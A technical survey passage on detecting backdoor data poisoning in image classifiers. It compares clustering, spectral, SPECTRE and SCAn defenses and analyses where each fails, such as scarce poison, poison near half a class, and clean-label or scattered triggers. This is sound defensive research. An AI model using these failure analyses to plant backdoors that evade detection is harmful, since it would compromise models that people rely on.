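The score can also be high when there are no groups. If a class's samples are spread evenly along a line and the clustering cuts the line in the middle, the average silhouette is 0.63 by the formula above. Two real Gaussian groups 4σ apart on a line score only slightly higher, about 0.7. Clean classes score much lower in ten dimensions because samples in the same cluster are far apart in the other nine. A silhouette score is therefore hard to interpret without a clean reference that has the same number of dimensions and comes from the same kind of network.

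### Retraining without the cluster

Sizes and distances describe only the shape of a class. Chen and colleagues got their best results from a test that uses the network's predictions, which they call exclusionary reclassification. The defender removes a suspicious cluster, trains a new network on everything else and runs the removed samples through it. Let l be the number of samples that the new network assigns to the class they are labelled with, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. The cluster counts as poisoned if

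l / p < 1

If the cluster contains stop signs labelled "speed limit", the new network should recognise them as stop signs because it hasn't learned the backdoor. It should still recognise most of the signs as speed limit signs if the cluster instead contains genuine ones, since it has learned from the remaining examples.

This was correct in all twenty cases. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. Some of these ratios don't match the percentages published beside them, but the percentages alone lead to the same conclusions. The new networks assigned more of each poisoned cluster to its original class than to its label, and at least 57% of each clean cluster to its label.

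The test also shows which class the poisoned images came from, so the defender can correct their labels instead of deleting them. Chen and colleagues relabelled the images this way for a digit network trained with 33% poison, then continued training the network on them. Training converged after 14 epochs, compared with 80 for a network trained from scratch. The test error of each class, which had been between 31% and 35%, fell to at most 1.6%.

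However, the test works only if the cluster is nearly pure. If much of the poison stays in the training set, the new network also learns the backdoor and assigns the removed poison to the target class. Xiang and colleagues point out that clusters are often not this pure, and that testing both clusters of every class requires training two networks per class, or 200 for a dataset with 100 classes.

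A clean-label attack should also pass the test, because the removed images are correctly labelled. Poison from many classes weakens the test too, because p counts only the most common of them. If the poison comes equally from nine classes, and the new network assigns just over 10% of it to the target class and spreads the rest evenly across those nine, l exceeds p and the cluster counts as clean.

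A clean cluster won't always pass either. The new network, trained without the cluster, recognised only 57% of the clean 5s and 62% of the merged digits, perhaps because the cluster contained most examples of one style or one digit. In a class with more varied images, removing one natural group could make the new network misclassify most of that group.

### The Bayesian information criterion

With a Gaussian mixture, the defender can test whether a class needs a second component at all. A second component never lowers the maximum likelihood, so the comparison has to include a penalty for extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

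BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

where n is the number of samples, m the number of free parameters and L the maximum likelihood. The defender fits mixtures with one, two, three or more components and chooses the one with the lowest BIC. If that is the mixture with a single component, the class counts as clean.

Counting the Gaussian components that BIC selects for each class works well on handwritten digits. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a review by Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), reports that BIC selected one component for clean classes and two for poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, BIC selected 18 components across the ten classes although only one class was poisoned, so a defender who treated every extra component as poison would have deleted many clean images.

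BIC selects the number of Gaussians needed to describe a distribution, and a single skewed group may need several. If two Gaussians fit a clean class even slightly better than one, the improvement in log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of samples, n, while the penalty grows only with ln n. BIC will therefore select a second component if the class is large enough. Chen and colleagues also tried the gap statistic, which compares the spread within clusters to that in artificial data without clusters, and report that it was largely unsuccessful.

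More features have the opposite effect because they increase the penalty. An extra component with its own covariance adds (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 parameters in k dimensions. The table shows how much the extra component must raise the log-likelihood in a class of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned samples.

| Features | Parameters added | Required rise in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 284 |
| 64 | 2,145 | 9,237 |
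| 512 | 131,841 | 567,741 |

The improvement from separating the poison doesn't grow in this way. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance and the shift is D standard deviations long, a second component raises the log-likelihood per sample by approximately

½ ln( 1 + ε(1 − ε)D² ) − H(ε)

where H(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) accounts for not knowing which group a sample belongs to. A shift of 8σ gives about 0.61 per sample, or 3,400 in total. That is ample with 10 features, but far too little with 64 or 512, although the two groups hardly overlap.

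Xiang and colleagues found this dependence in practice. On their residual network with 512 filters in the last layer, BIC selected one component for every class, including the poisoned one, in all 18 attacks. The same happened on MobileNetV2 and DenseNet. On their residual network with 64 filters in the last layer, BIC usually isolated the poison. By the calculation above, an 8σ shift alone wouldn't have been enough with 64 features, so the poisoned and clean samples probably also differed in their covariances, or the features were far from Gaussian.

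The defender can avoid most of the penalty by projecting the features first or by giving both components the same covariance. With a shared covariance, a second component adds only k + 1 parameters. In 512 dimensions, the required rise falls to about 2,200, and the 8σ shift would produce a larger rise than that. Sharing the covariance requires the stronger assumption that poisoned samples vary in the same way as clean ones.

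### One Gaussian against two

A likelihood-ratio test compares the same two models directly:

Λ = 2 ( ln L₂ − ln L₁ )

Here L₁ is the maximum likelihood with one Gaussian, and L₂ is the maximum likelihood with two. Under BIC, the defender chooses two components when Λ exceeds the number of added parameters times ln n. In a formal test, the defender instead picks a cut-off that Λ will rarely exceed for a clean class, such as once in a hundred times.

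Finding this cut-off is the difficult part. For many models, statisticians can look it up in the chi-squared distribution, but this doesn't work for mixtures. In a class with one group, the weight of the second component is zero and its mean could be anything, which violates the conditions behind the chi-squared result. The defender can instead draw artificial classes from the fitted single Gaussian and record how large Λ becomes by chance.

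The simulation gives a valid cut-off for Gaussian classes, but a clean class needn't be Gaussian. In an idealised one-dimensional calculation, if 5% of a class is poison at a distance of 4σ, fitting two Gaussians instead of one raises the log-likelihood by about 0.11 per sample. If the class is clean but exponentially distributed, the gain is at least 0.12. Most projected features will be less skewed than this, but a large Λ still isn't evidence of poison by itself. SCAn, which uses a test of this kind, relies on trusted clean samples to estimate how a class normally varies.

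### Checking how the network reacts

In *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) use BIC to choose the number of clusters but judge each cluster separately. Their method, Cluster Impurity, has four steps.

1. The defender fits mixtures with full covariances to the last hidden layer's features for each class, without reducing their dimension, and selects the number of components by BIC.
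2. They assign every image to its most probable component.
3. They blur all the images slightly, replacing each pixel with the average of a 2×2 block, and classify them again with the same network.
4. They delete every cluster in which blurring changes many of the predictions.

In the review's version, the impurity of a cluster W is the share of changed predictions, with h(x) as the blurred image:

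I(W) = share of x in W for which f(h(x)) ≠ f(x)

Blurring an image should weaken a small trigger, so the network should classify a poisoned plane labelled "bird" as a plane again, while still classifying a clean bird as a bird. The method can therefore accept several natural clusters in one class. It needs no retraining, and Guo and colleagues note that it can still work when poisoned samples outnumber clean ones.

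The first experiments used CIFAR-10, with one slightly altered pixel as the trigger. When 1,000 poisoned planes made up 17% of the bird class, 17 of the 18 clusters had low impurity and the other had much higher impurity. Across six trigger strengths, the method caught between 96% and 99% of the poison and removed at most 0.4% of the clean images. Activation clustering caught between 62% and 85% and removed at least a third of the clean birds, even though the experimenters specified which class and cluster to delete.

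Cluster Impurity did just as well with 1,000 poisoned images from each of three classes. Contamination was then 37.5%, above a 35% limit, but the method still caught at least 97.6% of the poisoned images and removed no more than 0.5% of the clean ones. After retraining, the attack success rate was close to zero in both experiments.

The same group got less favourable results in later experiments. On the wide network, the method found none of the 18 attacks because each class had only one component, which left no separate cluster to judge. On the compact network, it caught at least 89% of the poison in 16 of the 18 attacks. But when the trigger was four altered pixels, the method also removed between 44% and 56% of the clean images in the target class.

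The impurity cut-off also varied. A value of 0.2 was enough in the first experiments, but in 2020 Xiang and colleagues used values from 0.36 to 0.65, depending on the network, to avoid false alarms on clean data. Blurring evidently changes the predictions for some clean clusters too.

Whether the test works also depends on the kind of attack. It fails against a gradual change in brightness, as the results on handwritten digits showed. Guo and colleagues explain that removing the trigger doesn't change the prediction in a clean-label attack either, because the image already belongs to the target class.

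Guo and colleagues propose a test that avoids both problems but requires a few trusted images from each class. Their method, CCA-UD, first groups the features of the class under examination with DBSCAN, which treats dense regions as clusters and does not need their number in advance. For each cluster, the defender subtracts the mean features of the class's trusted images from the cluster mean, adds this difference to the features of trusted images from other classes, and lets the rest of the network classify the results. If the network assigns a large share of these images to the class under examination, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned.

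If a cluster contains only poisoned images, the difference estimates the feature shift Δ, so the test checks whether this shift can trigger the backdoor in other images. The difference between a natural cluster and its class should rarely have this effect. The test doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, but the cluster must consist mostly of poisoned images. Guo and colleagues report that the test outperformed earlier methods against several kinds of triggers, with and without changed labels.

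### When poison makes up half of the class

Tamang's September 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, examines defenses that rely on geometry alone. Tamang ran two detectors on CIFAR-10 and on 4,708 small chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. On each dataset, he did five training runs at each of four poisoning levels, including none, for forty runs in total. The trigger was a small fixed patch on images from any class other than the target.

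The first is the clustering detector with the 35% limit. The second converts each image's spectral score into a percentile rank r_i within its class. Tamang then combines the two, with the flag f_i equal to 1 for flagged images and 0 for the rest:

g_i = ½ r_i + ½ f_i

Tamang measured the spectral and combined scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. The table gives averages over five runs. The last column is not in the preprint but follows from how he ranks the images.

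| Dataset | Poison in dataset | ε | Poison caught by clustering | Spectral AUROC | Combined AUROC | Highest possible spectral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 | 0.851 |
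| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.778 |

The last row shows the double failure described earlier. Clustering flagged no images, so the combined score was just half the spectral rank, and combining the detectors added nothing.

The 35% limit probably explains why clustering failed. Even at 5% poisoning, a perfect split would have put 33.3% of the class in the smaller cluster, just under the limit, and poisoning 5.4% of the dataset would have been enough to exceed it.

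The preprint leaves the failure of the spectral score unexplained, but the movement of the class mean towards the poison would account for it. After the defender subtracts that mean, the clean group is centred at −εΔ and the poisoned group at (1 − ε)Δ. If the first principal component points along Δ, the squared distances of the two centres from zero differ by

(1 − ε)²‖Δ‖² − ε²‖Δ‖² = (1 − 2ε)‖Δ‖²

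The difference between the scores of poisoned and clean images is 82% of ‖Δ‖² when ε is 9%, 33% when ε is one third, and zero when ε is one half. Above one half, the clean images get the higher scores. The variance that poison adds, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², is greatest at one half, so PCA isn't the problem. Tamang could check this explanation by plotting the projections before squaring them, which should show two separate peaks.

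The published AUROC values also understate how well the spectral score performed. Tamang ranks images within each class but then pools the ranks of all classes. Every clean class has images in its top ranks, and if half of the target class is poison, not all the poison can rank near the top. On CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, even a score that ranked every poisoned image above every clean image of its class would reach an AUROC of only 0.778.

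On the chest X-rays, the measured values nearly equal the highest possible values at all three levels. The fall from 0.986 to 0.894 therefore comes almost entirely from pooling the ranks, with little due to the moving class mean. On CIFAR-10, we can work back to the ranking within the target class, where a poisoned image outranked a clean one about 97% of the time at 1% poisoning, 94% at 5% and 58% at 10%. The score still worked well with a third of the class poisoned and failed only nearer to one half, as the calculation predicts.

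Tamang also tried flagging an image only if it was both in the flagged cluster and in the top 10% of its class by spectral score. In one X-ray run at 5% poisoning, the cluster alone caught all 235 poisoned images, while the combined rule caught 145 (61.7%). Neither method flagged any clean images. The class had 1,449 images, so its top 10% held only about 145, all of them poisoned, and the combined rule could not have caught more.

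When half of a class is poisoned, a defender cannot tell which cluster is poison from the geometry of the class alone, because neither size nor distance from the mean distinguishes the two. Blurring the images or using trusted ones could still identify the poison, because neither method depends on which cluster is larger. Retraining is less certain to work, because removing the clean cluster would leave the new network with no clean examples of the class. It would then misclassify the removed images, so both clusters could fail the test.

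### False alarms on clean data

Without any poison, Tamang's clustering detector flagged no chest X-rays in five runs. In two of the five CIFAR-10 runs, it falsely flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, or 3.5% and 3.0% of the training set. Tamang suggests that some networks may learn visual subgroups within a class or respond to near-duplicates, but he didn't examine the flagged images.

Each clean class has 5,000 images, so if all the flagged images in a run came from a single class, the smaller clusters held 34.6% and 30.0% of that class, both within the 35% limit. That would match the uneven splits that Chen and colleagues saw in clean digits and road signs, where the smaller cluster held between 30% and 47%. It could also explain why the false alarms appeared in some runs but not others, since a slight change in a natural split can move it across the limit.

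A limit low enough to avoid flagging the clean cluster at 30.0% would also have missed the poisoned cluster found at 5% poisoning. The detector caught 96% of the poison in a class that was one third poison, so that cluster held at least 32% of the class.

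## Removing natural variation before looking for the shift

A defender can miss the shift when clean samples vary more in another direction, and can mistake an uneven natural split for poison. In both cases, the defender doesn't know how much clean samples normally vary in each direction. SPECTRE and SCAn first estimate this natural variation, then measure distances relative to it. SPECTRE estimates it from the poisoned class itself, while SCAn uses a small set of clean images from many classes.

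### Whitening with the clean covariance

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, rescale the features by whitening. With estimates μ̂ and Σ̂ of the clean mean and covariance, each feature vector x_i becomes

x̃_i = Σ̂^(−1/2) (x_i − μ̂)

If the estimates are right, clean samples now have variance 1 in every direction, and any variance above 1 comes from poison. PCA's first component is then the direction that best separates the two groups, because the noise is equal in all directions.

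The table returns to the class with a 4σ shift, 5% poison and a stronger natural direction.

| Variance | Original features | Whitened with the clean covariance | Whitened with the covariance of the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the shift | 1.76σ² | 1.76 | 1 |
| Along the natural direction | 3σ² | 1 | 1 |

Whitening with the covariance of the clean examples makes the shift the first principal component. But the defender can directly compute only the covariance of the whole class, including any poisoned examples. Whitening with that covariance makes the variance equal in every direction, so PCA cannot pick out the direction that separates the clean and poisoned groups. The groups are still four standard deviations apart, because whitening only stretches and rotates the data.

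Centring on the clean mean also helps because the class mean moves as poisoned samples are added, which makes the spectral score fail near 50% contamination. However, the defender can estimate the clean mean only while clean samples are a clear majority.

### Estimating the clean covariance from poisoned data

To estimate the clean covariance without knowing which samples are clean, Hayase and colleagues use an algorithm that Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2017. It assumes that clean features are Gaussian and looks for samples that don't fit.

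The algorithm pairs the samples and subtracts one sample in each pair from the other, so that the unknown mean cancels. It computes the covariance of these differences and checks whether any quadratic function of the features varies much more than it would in Gaussian data with that covariance. If one does, the algorithm deletes the samples with the most extreme values of that function and starts again. Once no such function remains, it uses the covariance to whiten the samples and estimates their mean with a similar filter.

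This can work because poison changes the tails of a distribution as well as its variance. In the example, after whitening with the covariance of the whole class, the average fourth power of a sample's distance from the mean along the shift is 5.8, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Subtracting pairs lowers it to 4.4, which is still above the Gaussian value. But clean features with heavy tails can look poisoned too, since exponentially distributed features would give 6 after the same subtraction.

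The guarantee for this algorithm requires on the order of d²/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hayase and colleagues' network has 4,096 features and each CIFAR-10 class has about 5,000 images, so they first project the features onto k principal components. Even with 20 components and 5% poison, k²/ε² is 160,000, so their experiments rely on the method working with far fewer samples than the guarantee requires. A later paper, *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, proves, only for a simplified setting, that a defence using SPECTRE as its filter prevents a model from learning backdoors.

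The projection uses ordinary PCA, so whitening can't recover a shift that the projection has discarded. Hayase and colleagues considered a robust version of PCA for this step, but it didn't improve the results.

### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, the defender has to score the samples. Projecting onto the leading direction works if the poison differs from clean samples mainly in that direction. Poison spread over many directions shows up better in the squared length of the whitened vector. SPECTRE uses a score that interpolates between these two. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) developed it in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* to find outliers of several kinds at once.

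Let S̃ be the average of x̃_i x̃_iᵀ over the class, and let λ₁ be its largest eigenvalue. The score is

τ_i = x̃_iᵀ Q x̃_i / tr(Q),  with  Q = exp( α (S̃ − I) / (λ₁ − 1) )

The exponential here is a matrix exponential, which keeps the eigenvectors of a matrix and exponentiates its eigenvalues. The score is therefore a weighted average of squared projections onto all k eigenvectors:

τ_i = Σ_j ω_j (v_j · x̃_i)²,  with ω_j proportional to exp( α (λ_j − 1) / (λ₁ − 1) )

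When α is 0, all directions have equal weight and the score is the squared length divided by k. As α grows, the weight concentrates on the leading direction, and the score approaches the squared projection onto it. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4 throughout, which gives the leading direction e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of a direction with variance 1. In the example with 20 components, the shift direction would receive 74% of the weight, and with 100 components it would receive 36%.

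The name comes from how Dong and colleagues derive the weights. They look for weights that favour high-variance directions but still spread over many directions, and they measure the spread by quantum entropy, a version of entropy for matrices.

Hayase and colleagues compared the scores on three attacks, two of which leave the poison in more than one group. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after they removed 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned.

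| Attack | Poisoned images | Left by squared length (α = 0) | Left at α = 4 | Left by one direction (α = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two groups | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three groups | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The single projection did badly on the first attack, even though that attack had the most poison. The poisoned images varied so much among themselves that the leading direction was 36 degrees away from the line between the two means. In the third attack, the poison stood out in only one direction, and squared length diluted that signal by including all the other directions.

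### Choosing the components and the class

No fixed number of components worked for every attack. Detecting a clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images worked only with about 55 components or fewer, because the clean features were too irregular in later components. Detecting another attack, with 31 poisoned images in two groups, required at least 85 because the weaker shift lay outside the earlier components.

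The defender chooses k by trial. For each value, they run the whole procedure, remove the suspected samples and compute the covariance of the rest. They then whiten the full class with this covariance and compute its average quantum entropy score. If the removed samples were poison, they lie far from the others after whitening and raise the average, so the defender keeps the k with the highest average score. Across the experiments, this choice caught 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. A fixed k of 20 caught 76.5% on average and 0% in the worst case, while a fixed k of 100 caught 86.8% on average and 4% in the worst case.

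The defender can use the same average to find the target class, by repeating the search for every class and picking the one with the highest result. This identified the right class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. But some class always has the highest result, even in a clean dataset, and the method then deletes samples from it. The defender therefore needs another test to decide whether the dataset is poisoned.

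### Results of SPECTRE

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a 32-layer residual network. In the attacks that change labels, poisoned images of trucks had the label "deer". The table shows how many poisoned images each method removed in a selection of the attacks.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Spectral score | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
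| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Pixels, three groups | 500 | 99% | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Pixels, three groups | 125 | 62% | 0 | 4 | 122 |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 96% | 2 | 40 | 249 |
| Clean-label | 125 | 84% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| Clean-label | 62 | 86% | 0 | 5 | 62 |

In the pixel and periodic attacks with at least 125 poisoned images, the attack success rate was at most 0.4% after filtering with SPECTRE and retraining. When 125 images carried a one-pixel trigger, filtering by the spectral score removed only clean deer images, and the attack success rate rose from 63% to 83%. Removing those clean images may have helped the attacker, but each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could explain some of the rise.

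The comparison is unfair to clustering. Hayase and colleagues used their knowledge of the poison to pick the cluster containing more of it, but they removed only 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, chosen at random from that cluster. If k-means had put all 125 poisoned images in a cluster with 27% of the clean ones, as in the one-dimensional calculation for a 4σ shift at 5% poison, this rule would have caught about 16. Clustering caught between 4 and 24 in the attacks of this size on deer. The clusters may have been better than the table suggests, but removing the whole cluster would have discarded many clean images.

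Hayase and colleagues also tested which steps mattered. With 125 images poisoned by a one-pixel trigger, the quantum entropy score caught none without whitening, 51 after whitening with the covariance of the whole class, and 124 after robust whitening. Whole-class whitening makes all variances equal, so the score should then depend only on squared length. That can still catch some poisoned samples, because they are longer than average. In the running example with ten components, the average squared length would be about 18 for poisoned samples and 10 for clean ones. With a hundred components, the averages would be 108 and 100, which are hard to tell apart. In two clean-label attacks with 125 poisoned images, whole-class whitening did as well as robust whitening or missed one more image.

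The results varied more across nine other pairs of classes. SPECTRE still caught at least 118 of 125 poisoned images for each pair when the trigger was a single pixel. When the poison formed three groups, it caught between 0 and 122. It caught only one of 125 dogs labelled as cats, and the attack success rate after retraining was 67%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the features of poisoned and clean images before the layer they examined.

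Like the spectral score, SPECTRE needs an estimate of the amount of poison, which it uses to decide how many samples to remove and to guide the robust filter. Hayase and colleagues found that removing more samples than were actually poisoned made little difference to the share of poison caught, but this test varied only the number removed. Contamination in their experiments never exceeded about 10%, so they did not test the estimator on a class that is one-third poison.

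### Learning the variation from other classes

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, avoid estimating the clean covariance from a poisoned class. Their detector, SCAn, treats each feature vector as a class mean plus variation:

r_i = μ_c + e_i

In face recognition, μ_c would represent the person and e_i the lighting, pose and expression in one photograph. SCAn assumes that e_i follows the same Gaussian distribution in every class, with covariance Σ_e, so a defender can estimate Σ_e from a few clean images of many classes and apply it to a class that may contain poison.

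For each class, SCAn compares a fit with one mean to a fit with two. It starts by dividing the samples at random, estimates a mean for each group and moves every sample to the group whose mean is nearer in the whitened distance:

(r_i − μ_g)ᵀ Σ_e⁻¹ (r_i − μ_g)

It repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. The test statistic is again a likelihood ratio, which here reduces to the total fall in squared whitened distance:

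J_c = Σ_i [ (r_i − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_e⁻¹ (r_i − μ_c) − (r_i − μ_g(i))ᵀ Σ_e⁻¹ (r_i − μ_g(i)) ]

Here μ_g(i) is the mean of the group that contains sample i. Because J is positive even for clean classes, SCAn compares it across classes. It subtracts the median J from each class's J and divides the difference by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme classes hardly affect. SCAn treats a class as poisoned if the absolute value of the result exceeds e², or about 7.39.

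Tang and colleagues justify the cut-off with a chi-squared distribution and report a confidence level above 1 − 10⁻⁹. The chi-squared result doesn't hold for mixtures, but its constants cancel when SCAn compares classes. The confidence level still assumes that J is normally distributed across clean classes, and a dataset with ten classes has too few to establish that.

### SCAn and the shared-covariance mixture

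SCAn fits almost the same model as a two-component Gaussian mixture with a shared covariance, except that it fixes the covariance in advance instead of estimating it from the class itself. Fixing the covariance prevents a component from collapsing onto a single image and leaves only the two means to estimate. SCAn also assigns each sample entirely to one group and ignores group sizes, so it places the boundary halfway between the means. Apart from details in how it estimates the means, SCAn is k-means on whitened features.

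In the running example, k-means on the original features splits the class along the natural direction. After whitening with Σ_e, that split reduces the squared distance by 0.64 per sample, while the best split along the shift reduces it by 0.96. SCAn should split this class along the shift, with a J about 50% higher than that of a clean class of the same size. With 20% poison, J would be about four times as high.

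The boundary still drifts when few images are poisoned, as it does for ordinary k-means, so at 5% contamination SCAn may identify the right class but flag 27% of that class's clean images.

The assumption of shared variation matters just as much. Suppose a clean class has three times the average class's variance in one direction. Splitting the class along that direction would reduce the squared whitened distance by 1.9 per sample, twice as much as in the class with 5% poison. Tang and colleagues saw a milder case in a large dataset of faces, where people with both baby and adult photographs had higher scores than other clean classes but well below the poisoned ones.

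### Poison from a single class

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for backdoors that work only on images from one class. In most backdoors, the trigger works regardless of what else is in the image, so it dominates the features. When the trigger works on only one class, the features also depend on the content of that class. In a plot of the first two principal components, such an attack's poisoned samples overlapped with the clean ones. Qi and colleagues found that the two groups were clearly separate when the network was trained with standard data augmentation, so the overlap also depends on training.

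SCAn can find this poison for two reasons. It measures the shift relative to Σ_e, so even a small shift can stand out if clean samples vary little in that direction. Also, the poisoned samples share an original class as well as a trigger, so they are likely to vary around a common mean, as the model assumes. Poison from many classes could form several groups, which a model with two means would fit less well.

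The largest tests covered 1,376 poisoned networks on German road signs and 320 on CIFAR-10 for each type of attack, and used 1,000 clean images to estimate the variation. The table shows the share of clean classes that each detector flagged when its cut-off was loose enough to catch 99% of the poisoned classes.

| Dataset | Backdoor works on | SCAn | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | Any class | 0% | 0% |
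| Road signs | One class | 0.15% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any class | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | One class | 0% | 47.8% |

These rates count classes, not images, so they don't measure how much poison the defender could remove or how many clean images the defender would lose in the process.

The poison also made up a large share of the target class. In the single-class attacks on road signs, 800 poisoned images were added to a class of about 900 on average, for an ε of 47%. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 poisoned images gave an ε of 17%. Tang and colleagues also report scores far above those of clean classes on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs, with 2% of the training set poisoned. That would be about 25,600 images in a class that normally has 1,280. Because J is a sum over images, a class twenty times the usual size could stand out even if it formed a single group, so this result is weak evidence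 that the class split into two.

### The cost of clean data

A defender can use SCAn without knowing the amount of poison, but needs clean images. Tang and colleagues first used 10% of the dataset as the clean set and found that 0.3% was still enough to identify the target class. They also mixed poison into the clean set, and detection still worked until poison made up more than 17% of each class. A defender can't reuse Σ_e from another network, because across 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the differences between estimates were about as large as the estimates themselves.

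The comparison across classes also requires most classes to be clean. With 1% clean data, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. With 18% clean data, it could handle attacks on 21 of the 43 road-sign classes.

SCAn can also screen inputs to a deployed model one at a time, but it needs about 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable. It refits the groups for every new image, which took 13.6 seconds per image in a test in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022). In the same paper, SCAn's F1 score fell from 93.5% to 33.5% when the trigger differed from image to image.

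### Later tests

Independent tests support the concern that SCAn groups clean images with poisoned ones. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) adapted SCAn to search a training set and found that it put nearly all the poisoned images in one group, along with many clean ones. The adapted version identified the poisoned class only on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters.

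Scarce poison causes a different problem. *WPDA* (2024) tests an attack on image frequencies. SCAn removed 492 of the 500 poisoned images from CIFAR-10, but the remaining eight were enough to keep the backdoor working. When only 0.004% of the dataset was poisoned, which is two images on CIFAR-10, SCAn found none. It also missed the attack at 1% poisoning on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with a hundred classes. The poison would have made up half of the target class, but this alone can't explain the failure, because SCAn removed 991 of 1,000 poisoned images from Tiny ImageNet, where they would have outnumbered the clean images in their class two to one.

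In a clean-label attack from May 2026, the target class didn't stand out. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports SCAn scores of 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 on a subset of ImageNet, far below the cut-off of 7.39.

SPECTRE has also given uneven results outside its original experiments. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on distilled datasets, which replace a large training set with a small synthetic one, and specified which class to search. SPECTRE separated the poison on SVHN, a benchmark of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, a set of object photographs. This may be partly because distillation leaves few samples for estimating a covariance.

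## Attacks that leave a weak or scattered shift

Whitening makes a shift easier to see only if enough poisoned samples share one. In their paper on proactive detection, Qi and colleagues ran four detectors on the same poisoned datasets with the same network architecture, ResNet-18. For each attack, they looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which the backdoor still worked well, since an attacker has good reason to plant as little poison as possible. The table shows some of their results, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives the percentage of poisoned images caught, then the percentage of clean images flagged.

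| Dataset and attack | ε | Activation clustering | Spectral score | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no poison | 0 | – / 3.5 | – / 15.0 | – / 2.4 | – / 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, patch (BadNets) | 3% | 100 / 2.5 | 100 / 4.2 | 100 / 1.5 | 100 / 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, patch (Trojan) | 3% | 0 / 3.5 | 18.0 / 4.5 | 100 / 1.9 | 100 / 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, faint blended image | 3% | 65.6 / 3.6 | 91.8 / 4.2 | 93.1 / 0 | 100 / 2.0 |
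| CIFAR-10, sample-specific (Dynamic) | 3% | 0 / 4.8 | 68.0 / 4.3 | 96.0 / 0 | 100 / 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, correctly labelled (Turner and colleagues) | 3% | 0 / 5.6 | 58.7 / 4.3 | 100 / 1.9 | 100 / 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, works on one class (TaCT) | 3% | 0 / 4.5 | 25.3 / 4.4 | 0 / 1.6 | 100 / 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, sample-specific (SSBA) | 17% | 93.1 / 3.1 | 94.7 / 28.7 | 92.4 / 0 | 92.8 / 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, correctly labelled (SIG) | 20% | 99.5 / 2.6 | 99.0 / 28.6 | 98.0 / 0 | 99.0 / 13.3 |
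| CIFAR-10, warped image (WaNet) | 33% | 94.8 / 3.8 | 87.2 / 48.0 | 87.7 / 0 | 88.7 / 22.7 |
| Road signs, correctly labelled (SIG) | – | 80.2 / 8.1 | 61.2 / 49.8 | 64.3 / 1.0 | 39.1 / 8.5 |
| Road signs, warped image (WaNet) | – | 0 / 3.3 | 54.0 / 49.7 | 93.1 / 1.6 | 0 / 10.2 |
| Road signs, works on one class (TaCT) | – | 99.5 / 9.6 | 98.7 / 25.3 | 100 / 2.6 | 0 / 5.5 |

The values of ε for CIFAR-10 can be calculated from the spectral score's false positives, because that method deletes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images from every class, apparently up to half of the class. The same calculation doesn't work for the road-sign classes because their sizes differ too much. Researchers have also designed poisoning to suppress the separation between poisoned and clean images, and most of these detectors then miss most or all of the poisoned images.

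### Too few samples or too small a shift

In six of the CIFAR-10 attacks, ε was about 3%, or 150 poisoned images in a class of roughly 5,000. Activation clustering detected none of the poisoned images in four of these attacks, but it detected at least 93% in the three attacks where ε was 17% or more.

This fits the one-dimensional calculation for k-means. At 3% contamination, k-means isolates the poison only if the shift is at least about 5.5 standard deviations long. With 512 features, 5,000 samples and unit noise, PCA begins to find the shift at about 3.3 standard deviations. Between these two lengths, PCA gives the spectral score a useful direction, but k-means still can't isolate the poison along it. This could explain why the score caught between 18% and 68% of the poison in the four attacks that clustering missed entirely. Catching half of the poison didn't help much, though. After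 filtering and retraining, the correctly labelled attack still succeeded 54% of the time, and the Dynamic attack 60%.

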